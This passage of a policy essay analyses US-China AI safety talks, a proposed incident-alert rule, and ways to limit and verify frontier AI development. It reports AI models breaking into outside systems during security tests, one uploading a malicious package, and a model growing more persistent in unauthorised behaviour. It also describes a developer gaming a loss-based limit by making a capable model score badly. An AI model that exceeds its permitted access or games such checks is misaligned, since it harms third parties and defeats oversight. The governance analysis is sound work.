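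The governments had thus agreed to open a channel without publicly settling what they would communicate through it. A week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Bessent still "plans to propose" a notification process. In a speech on 10 November, he still described the dialogue as something the two countries were establishing, according to *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026). He expected it to cover the testing of advanced models before release, human judgment over the technology, and the alert channel, according to the summary of the speech in *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026).

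The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The article does not mention the channel or a completed November round. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence but did not define the term.

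The next day Bessent announced something much bigger, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account contains no such agreement, and Bessent's own wording shifted. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he speaks first of "any military decisions" and then only of "major" military actions. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. Neither side's officers would know which version to hold the other to, so the agreement deserves much less weight than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

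### Mandate and delegations

A mandate should specify whether officials are there to exchange information or to negotiate. MacCarthy and Schonander want them only to exchange information, through regular contact between specialists in government agencies, who would compare their methods for finding and reducing the risks of AI models. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. China might improve its tests for biological misuse after hearing how American testers work, or vice versa, but neither country would make its own improvements conditional on the other's.

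Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, has written that the goals should include agreements that constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both aims go too far for the next phase, because red lines require trust that the two governments have not yet rebuilt.

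The narrow mandate has the advantage of hardly depending on trust. A better test for dangerous biology is useful to China whether or not the United States uses it too, so neither country has to check what the other does. But the mandate does not reduce the incentive to hurry. A company that gains three months by skipping a test may skip it even if it knows how to run it. A narrow exchange therefore seems the right way to start, as long as neither government presents it as a restraint. The rival proposals roughly agree on the incident channel. MacCarthy and Schonander allow for a promise to make contact when something urgent happens, and Triolo's crisis mechanism could not work without one.

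The usual lesson drawn from Geneva is that the delegations should match. MacCarthy and Schonander ask both sides to pair officials senior enough to make decisions with people who understand the technology. In September the delegations matched, at least at the top, but both were led by trade negotiators. Bessent came with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and He Lifeng with China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang. They had the authority that the Chinese team in Geneva may have lacked, but their job is to trade concessions, which a technical exchange is supposed to avoid.

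Matching is hard because the people who understand frontier models mostly work outside government. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries. Singer suggests that the US government work closely with frontier developers, who can also warn officials before they give away a trade secret, but keep the companies' own interests in mind. Those interests matter for variety because, if only the largest laboratories advise the delegations, the two governments will probably come to favour tests that suit large laboratories. Universities and smaller developers would be a useful check and are easy to invite.

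### A short agenda or a long one

MacCarthy and Schonander would start with three risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output that could wreck critical infrastructure. The two sides would compare how they test for each risk before release and how they reduce it afterwards. Singer would also begin with testing, including the use of "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. But he says neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields like biology that could itself raise the risk. Officials would need to decide in advance what to withhold, because describing a test for a dangerous capability in detail can come close to describing the capability itself.

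Chinese scholars have made some of the most detailed proposals. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, borrows a scheme from the International AI Safety Report and divides the agenda into three parts:

- **Misuse by non-state actors.** The governments could name categories of infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Xiao thinks early cooperation is most promising here.
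- **Malfunctions.** A joint technical group would meet regularly to compare testing methods, ways of classifying risk and release practices.
- **Effects on society.** These include the protection of children, jobs and education, and may be the least politically sensitive subjects.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposes building on the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. According to aisafetychina's summary, Sun would extend it to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and add working-level procedures for assessing and controlling risk. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two sides would need red lines that both can accept. This would turn the statement into rules that officers could follow, but each military would have to disclose more about its command systems than it probably wants to.

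Cai Cuihong of Fudan University agrees with the Americans on keeping the agenda limited, but for a different reason. Cai worries that governments will use AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. Cai thinks China would share test methods and incident reports on equal terms but would not submit to reviews that the United States designed alone.

The long agenda has some value because officials who meet about children's safety will at least know each other when something goes wrong with a cyber tool. But the easy subjects could crowd out the hard ones while both governments report progress. A reasonable compromise would give the hard subjects a technical group with its own meeting schedule. Xiao also acknowledges that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda, which leaves Washington to set much of the programme.

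Open-weight models could bring the aims of easing competition and keeping national innovation varied into conflict. Bessent told Axios that Chinese open models reach 80% or 90% of the power of American ones "without guardrails". MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the security of open models belongs on the agenda as an unsolved technical problem, but they warn against using the talks to push China into restricting them. China would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. The restrictions would also hurt countries outside the talks, since many of their developers build on those models.

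### The "chips for safety" dispute

Under a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced chips and China would promise stronger AI safety measures in return. The deal would appeal to China. According to Stanciuc, chip controls are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* also describes a Chinese effort to prevent new controls and tariffs. The deal would also give China a direct, material reason to keep its promises, and it is hard to think of anything else of comparable value that the United States could offer.

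Singer says Washington should reject the deal, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and so does McGuire, although he wants tighter controls. China would keep the chips even if it later dropped its safety measures. The deal would also lead each government to treat its safety work as a favour to the other. China would then have a reason to weaken that work whenever Washington tightened a control, even where the work protected Chinese cities.

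MacCarthy and Schonander apply the same rule to their own government, which makes the separation fair. If chips stay out of the talks, the United States shouldn't use the talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models either. Xiao asks for a smaller concession, that neither side impose new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting. Washington would give up little, since the request concerns timing.

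So far the separation has held, though without the courtesy that Xiao asked for. Greer said that chip controls were excluded from the September talks. In November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the presidents met anyway. But both wanted to preserve a trade truce, so their meeting is weak evidence that the separation would hold if relations were worse.

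### Deciding what to report

The American proposal covers incidents that could affect national security. Each government would judge for itself which incidents qualify, and an embarrassed government could decide that almost none do. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted after the September summit that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Xiao's longer list includes major safety incidents, large failures in critical infrastructure, significant AI-enabled cyber events, newly found vulnerabilities and "unexpected frontier model behavior". The last category is too broad for an emergency line because developers see unexpected behaviour all the time.

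A better trigger might be whether the other country could suffer from the event or misread it. Xiao's own argument points this way. She fears that a government with little time and less trust will mistake a technical failure for an attack and retaliate. A draft rule built on that fear could read as follows, with the deadlines as placeholders:

1. **Trigger.** An AI system acts outside the limits its operator set, and it enters a computer system in another country, releases something that can spread there, or does something that another government could mistake for an attack.
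2. **Reporting.** Whoever discovers this tells its own government within 24 hours. That government alerts the other within another 24 hours, even if nobody knows the cause yet.
3. **Content.** The alert gives times, affected systems, signs that defenders should look for, and whether the AI is still active. It leaves out model weights and test methods.
4. **Confidentiality.** The receiving government may warn its own defenders, but may not publish the alert or use it to justify sanctions.
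5. **Follow-up.** The sender gives a fuller account within 30 days, and both sides review all alerts twice a year.

Xiao proposes starting with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and building a crisis mechanism later. This seems wiser than copying the Cold War "red telephone", to which some have compared the new channel. An incident involving a stray software package needs to reach someone who can read a server log, possibly in the middle of the night, but it does not need to reach a president.

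### Trying the rule on the cases of 2026

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it saw no attempt at concealment. It disclosed the four cases between 30 July and 9 September, before the two governments had agreed on any incident channel.

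Brown's report also includes a case in the opposite direction in which, according to Bessent, the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. The table applies the draft rule to these events and to an imagined variant in which a Chinese company is the victim of a break-in.

| Incident | Who tells whom | What the sender would fear to reveal | What the receiver would fear to reveal |
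|---|---|---|---|
| Claude enters an American company's system | Anthropic tells the victim and Washington; Beijing gets no alert | Nothing, as no alert leaves the country | Nothing |
| Claude enters a Chinese company's system (imagined) | Anthropic tells Washington, which tells Beijing | What an unreleased model can do, and which flaw it used | What Chinese monitoring can and cannot see |
| Claude uploads a malicious package to a public repository | Anthropic tells the repository's operator, then Washington, which tells every country at risk | The same, and the company's possible liability | Which of its systems had installed the package |
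| Kimi sends Chinese data to Anthropic | Anthropic tells Washington, which tells Beijing | How Anthropic noticed, and how much it read | How sensitive the data are |

The imagined case shows why speed matters more than completeness. Chinese defenders would see a skilled intrusion from the United States, and they would expect a spy agency to call it an accident too. The message is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything and gives times and addresses that the victim can check against its own records, because a spy would have little reason to point out an undiscovered break-in. Under the draft rule, Beijing would hear within 48 hours of Anthropic's discovery, but those hours start only when the company notices. A compulsory one-day deadline would also be a big step for Washington, since Bessent says that even the government's reviews of new models are voluntary.

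The first call about the malicious package should go to the repository's operator, not to Beijing, because the operator can remove the package faster than any government can. A private line between two capitals would also be the wrong way to issue the warning, since a developer in Seoul or Warsaw could install the package as easily as one in Shanghai.

The Kimi case shows why the draft requires whoever discovers an incident to report it. If that duty fell only on the developer's government, Beijing would have had to report a leak it might not have known about.

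An open Chinese model helped stop the attack that OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face. Xiao takes this as evidence for international cooperation, but it is at least as much evidence for open models, because the defenders needed no official's permission to use one. This suggests some modesty about what government talks and an incident channel would add.

### How a channel fails

A channel can fail because nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. Six months earlier, Beijing had cancelled several sets of military talks and suspended climate talks in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. In both cases the equipment worked and the refusal was political. Regular test calls cannot prevent such refusals, but they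 can show early that responses are getting slower. Standing permission for a duty officer to accept alerts would remove one reason for delay.

Disputes over other issues can also disrupt the talks. The September dialogue took place within the trade consultations, and Global Times reports that China plans to handle follow-up there too. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If it collapses, the people who would have to cancel the tariff meetings also run the AI talks. Moving the contact points into technical agencies before the truce expires would be an easy precaution.

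American officials have also weakened the talks by tying them to American superiority. In May, Bessent said the discussions were possible because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). If Washington's willingness to talk depends on its lead, that willingness will weaken as the gap narrows, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that rivals take the most risks.

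Finally, the governments may keep the channel open but take their real grievances elsewhere. China's national vulnerability database publicly identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after the release of Kimi K3. A suspected backdoor is the sort of thing that a working channel could handle privately first. Several signs would show that the channel is decaying:

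- alerts only repeat what companies have already published;
- a scheduled round passes and nobody sets a date for the next;
- the delegations contain trade officials but no engineers;
- one government announces an understanding that the other never mentions.

Bessent's claim about military decisions already fits the last of these.

### The countries outside the room

Two-party talks are easier to arrange than larger ones. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that only China and the United States can bring the rest of the world into an effective framework. Singer expects the two countries to lay the foundation for a global conversation. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky (*Bessent*, 2026) that other countries might follow the precedent set by a notification mechanism.

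The arrangement has drawbacks for other countries. They may learn late, or never, about a fault in a model that their hospitals and banks use. Tests that American and Chinese officials work out between themselves could become the standard that a Korean or French developer has to meet. The two governments might also settle a dispute in a way that harms other countries, for instance by agreeing to discourage open models. Cai warns that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers.

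The two governments disagree about involving more countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be a sufficient framework for global governance, called for the UN to remain the main channel, with two-party talks alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Trump took the same position in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

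MacCarthy and Schonander suggest a middle course in which the talks slowly grow into a network of specialist agencies with no power to regulate. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, is a partial model, but it left out China.

Including more countries in the alerts would be easier than including them in the talks, because a country needs only a contact point to receive a warning. Telling Seoul about a malicious package would not be the kind of global governance that Kratsios objects to. Washington and Beijing could promise to warn any affected country when they warn each other, and to publish a short summary once the danger has passed. Even without that promise, a middle power could set up its own contact point and require companies that sell AI there to report incidents to it directly. This would work best if several countries asked for the same report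 in the same form.

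## Agreeing limits on AI development and checking them

Unlike talks and alerts, an agreed limit would restrict how fast the two AI powers can build, but both could gain from it. In the simplest case of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each of two teams can expect a payoff of 0.25 at the safety level they end up choosing, and 0.5 if both keep to full safety. Neither team can reach the higher payoff alone, so they need an agreement, and each needs a way to check that the other is keeping it.

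The parties would have to decide, roughly in this order:

1. what to limit: a use of AI, a capability, a quantity of computing or the pace of development;
2. the trigger, meaning the measurement or event that brings the limit into force;
3. who checks;
4. what follows a breach.

### What the company leaders asked for

On 23 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. According to Roytburg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

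Neither AI power took up the offer. President Trump had told the General Assembly that week that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The day after the Council met, he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department), which suggests that he would rather prosecute harm afterwards than limit development beforehand. He added that China also wanted to leave AI where it was. A few hours later Xi, standing next to him, said that AI development should always stay under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as some openness to setting boundaries. But Xi named no boundary, and nobody can check whether AI is "under human control" until the parties define control.

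The companies also met suspicion at home, where analysts and former government evaluators thought that both were courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). They may be right, but a company can be honest about a danger and still prefer the rules that suit it best. On the day of the Council meeting, American lawmakers proposed a much harsher limit. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry, though it would bind only one of the two rival powers.

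### Companies that paused on their own

Anthropic has faced the same dilemma as the two teams. It once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and its new policy pointed to what could happen if one developer paused alone.

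Even so, in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This training stage rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company acted because its models had broken into Hugging Face and because a coming model, Astra, showed signs of reaching the company's "Critical" level of skill in cyberattacks. Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

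In a longer stop, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. The company explained the halt in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

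These pauses show that a leading company can stop and restart without collapsing. OpenAI has since made stopping easier. It now trains its frontier models offline and can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Developers would need that ability to comply with any treaty that required them to stop.

But OpenAI chose the trigger, did the checking and decided when to resume. Both pauses were also short compared with American models' seven-month lead over Chinese ones, so we learn little from them about what a company would do if it risked losing first place by pausing. And OpenAI was running short of computing power, so slowing some of its work may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seemed. It had frozen new sign-ups for its $200 subscription, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue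 AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

Altman also talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. All the frontier companies had by then signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was pausing, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### The antitrust question

Rival companies that agree to slow AI development may break antitrust law. It forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually leave buyers with higher prices or worse products. A company is free to slow down on its own for any reason.

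By mid-September, Amodei and Altman were both saying that AI development needed to slow (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

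Saying similar things in public is not the same as making an agreement, so the subscribers may well lose. The suit still gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep its safety staff away from rivals' safety staff. Each laboratory could adopt the same limit separately, which is legally safer but weaker, because each can drop the limit whenever it likes. A government order avoids the legal risk altogether, since a company that obeys a law has not colluded with anyone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for both joint action by the laboratories and government measures that change incentives and help with monitoring.

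The subscribers' worry also matters for diversity, because four companies that may lawfully agree on how fast to develop AI could also agree on tests that no other company can pass. If a government grants a waiver, the waiver should cover test results, incidents and the triggers for a pause, and exclude prices and customers. A regulator and some smaller developers should attend the companies' discussions.

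### Choosing what to limit

One option is to ban a particular use of AI, such as Amodei's example of helping to make biological weapons. This ban would not take legitimate business from anyone. Making these weapons is already illegal under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, to which both AI powers belong, but the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. An AI ban would therefore have to place duties on developers, such as testing each model for this kind of help and blocking it. The ban would let governments practise verification on an easy subject, but it would do little to slow the race because the two powers are not competing to develop this use.

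The parties can limit **capability** by agreeing that nobody builds or releases a system that can do some dangerous thing until certain safeguards exist. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies this approach within one company. A model that reaches its "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Capability limits follow the danger most closely, but they depend on reliable tests. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has warned that capability tests are not on track to fill the role such commitments give them. OpenAI now wants shared thresholds for the whole industry, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. It has not said where the threshold would lie or how a developer would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

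A limit based on computing might apply to any model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers know this number before they start, and inspectors can estimate it from the chips and electricity used. This is the easiest limit to check, but computing is only an indirect measure of capability, and the relationship between the two changes over time.

**The pace.** The parties could let development continue, but more slowly. They would need a measure of progress that works for every developer.

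The choice between a ceiling and a speed limit determines who gains, and I think negotiators would fight about this more than about anything technical. Suppose American models lead by seven months. If both countries accept a ceiling at the present American level for a year, China catches up after seven months. If both instead halve their speed, the gap in capability stays the same and China needs fourteen months to reach the present American level. Washington would presumably want the speed limit and Beijing the ceiling. A ceiling would also help middle powers, whose developers could use the time to catch up. But more developers would then have similar capabilities when the ceiling lifts, and close rivals take the most risks. Anyone who proposes a ceiling should therefore say in advance how it would rise and what safeguards would apply at each step.

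### How a computing threshold wears out

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ / 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, in two years. The last column of the table converts operations into processors, assuming each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in training.

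| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Processors needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

With cooling, 29,000 such processors draw about 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company. The 800 draw about one megawatt, as much as some large office buildings.

The fall may be less steep in practice. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, a technique saves little at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A technique may therefore help less on 800 processors than it did in a company's biggest runs. This difference probably matters less over the table's range, a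 factor of about 200, than over the factor of 100,000 in Davidson's example.

A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is already out of date. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a rule based only on that number did not even cover the Hugging Face break-in. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. At a sixfold gain each year, this tenfold cut offsets about fifteen months of progress, after which the threshold is out of date again.

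This complicates treaties that rely on counting chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) points out that one such plan would let researchers publish better algorithms freely because it assumes inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if smaller clusters are enough. Another user replied that the claim covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶. That seems right, and McCandlish himself says that computing remains an important basis for AI research. Inspectors can still use a threshold to decide where to look first. It should expire after a year unless the parties renew it, and a capability test should be able to overrule it in either direction.

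### Measuring the pace

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring progress by pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −log p over a set of unseen texts, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. As Kaplan describes the proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some milestone.

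The measure still works when models have mastered the usual benchmarks, and it shows that progress has sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to the start of 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. An improvement that used to take seven months now takes one. If diplomats met twice a year to adjust a limit, developers would reach it long before the next meeting.

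However, much of a model's capability is not reflected in its loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. A limit on loss would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

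Developers could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns every Z a probability of zero, and since −log 0 is infinite, its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this trick at once but might miss a subtler one, so they would have to read the training algorithms and data, which are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets.

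Larsen and colleagues worry more about what they call overhang, the build-up of unused methods as researchers keep finding better ones during a pause. If the limit ends or somebody breaks it, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without it. Thieves could also pass the methods to a rival. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because it provides more time and because a standard can improve once it exists. They would like it to cover research on algorithms as well, which would deal with the overhang, but inspectors would find that research much harder to check than the number of processors.

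### Who checks, and what they learn

Each means of verification catches some violations, misses others and gives something away:

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations by developers | Sudden changes, and figures that do not match other records | Whatever the developer leaves out | Research plans and the division of computing power |
| Inspection of data centres | Undeclared buildings, extra processors, unusual power use | The purpose of a computing job, unless inspectors can read its records | Security weaknesses, customers, military work |
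| Accounting for chips from factory to data centre | Missing processors and large hidden stocks | Small clusters, and chips sold before the counting began | Purchases and the location of sensitive sites |
| Shared testing of models | Dangerous capabilities | Models that nobody submits, and skills that a test fails to bring out | A model's weaknesses, and how the testers work |

The methods work much better together. Suppose chip records show 100,000 processors at a site whose owner declares a training run on 30,000. If the site draws enough electricity to run all of them, inspectors can ask what the other 70,000 are doing before they read any code.

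Some companies have started making declarations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access like that of its own risk staff. Amodei wants the law to require something similar. His principles for legislation, as listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", audits, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

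An early trial of such access shows how hard it would be between rivals. In October, METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, went into Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An American company that withholds this much from readers of a friendly American evaluator's report is unlikely to open its files to a Chinese inspector, and Chinese companies would probably be just as reluctant to open theirs to an American one.

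It is probably best to let inspectors see a great deal and report very little. They might tell the other government only whether a developer kept the limit, broke it or refused to let them check. That government would then have to trust the inspectors, so each side should choose some of them, and the rest could come from countries that neither side regards as the other's client. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for testing. A neutral technical body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors would test models against those standards and issue certificates. China could build its own version or rely on the American one. Beijing seems unlikely to accept a system designed in Washington, so a jointly written standard with separate national auditors looks more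 realistic.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

People who propose inspections often have nuclear treaties in mind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from them. The comparison holds in one respect for inspectors, who can count advanced chips because, like enriched uranium, they are physical things that few producers can make. But AI differs from nuclear weapons in that the computing power needed to build a model of a given capability falls sixfold every year, people can copy a model onto a disk, and private companies sell AI to hospitals and banks.

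In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the works in Hatz's review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Beijing would probably respond the same way to a limit on the speed of AI development that preserved a seven-month American lead. According to the same work, the Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

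That success should worry everyone else. Rivals apparently find it easiest to agree on limits for third parties, and some of the works that Hatz reviews object that a "club" of advanced states deepens the division between those with the technology and those without. Most people accept this for nuclear weapons because few want more countries to have them. But an AI treaty that restrained only newcomers would ease tension between two countries by sacrificing the variety of AI development in all the others. Any limit that the AI powers ask others to accept should therefore bind the AI powers first.

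### After a breach

An agreement can survive some cheating if the parties discover it before the cheater gains too much. They could respond in steps:

1. The suspicious government asks for an explanation, through the incident channel or privately between agencies, and the other has a week to answer.
2. If the answer doesn't satisfy it, neutral inspectors visit the site within 30 days.
3. If they find a breach or cannot get in, the offender stops the training run and loses access to shared test results.
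4. If it carries on, the other side may suspend its own limit.

The last step is the real deterrent, because no court can compel either power. It is also dangerous, since it restarts the race with more distrust than before. The earlier steps mainly prevent anyone from reaching it by mistake, because a faulty meter or a badly described computing job could easily look like cheating.

Detecting breaches quickly matters more the longer a limit lasts, because unused research accumulates. If inspectors need two months to establish a breach, a cheater that returns to its normal pace gains about two months. After a year's pause, it could also apply a year of unused research at once and gain far more. A long limit therefore needs either quicker checks than a short one or regular increases that let developers use some of the accumulated research.

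A failing agreement should show signs before anyone leaves it. A company's models might get much better while its declared computing stays flat, or staff and money might move to work the limit does not cover, such as reinforcement learning when the limit is on loss. Inspectors might increasingly report that they could not tell whether the limit was being kept, and a government might start to describe the limit as a favour to the other side.

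### The cost to smaller developers

Heavy testing favours rich companies, even when nobody intends it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. A start-up would need the same share, so this requirement is reasonably fair. But the staffing is harder for small companies. When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Keeping one member of each team on duty around the clock takes about 15 people. OpenAI can easily spare them, but they would be a quarter of the staff at a company with 60 employees.

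Requiring a licence makes matters worse for start-ups, because a start-up with one product earns nothing while it waits for approval, whereas a large company has other products to sell. After a few years, competitive pressure might fall simply because fewer companies remain.

Supporters of limits reply that duties can rise with capability. Such a scheme might look like this:

| What the model can do | What the developer must do |
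|---|---|
| No dangerous skill in a short standard test | File a brief declaration |
| Real help with cyberattacks or weapons | Accept outside testing and protect the model from theft |
| Frontier capability in dangerous fields, or in AI research itself | Accept resident evaluators, data-centre inspections and the agreed limit on pace |

A Japanese group that trains a large model for factory robots would stay in the first row, however much computing it used. So would most university laboratories. Anthropic's proposal protects small developers differently, by applying the lower computing threshold only to large ones. McCandlish expects the proposal to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic gets more capability out of each operation.

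The reply is good for now, but it gets weaker as algorithms improve, because small developers will then be able to build models that belong in the second row. An exemption based on size would leave a growing gap, since a dangerous model is no safer when a small company builds it. Duties based on capability would start to fall on the developers they were meant to spare.

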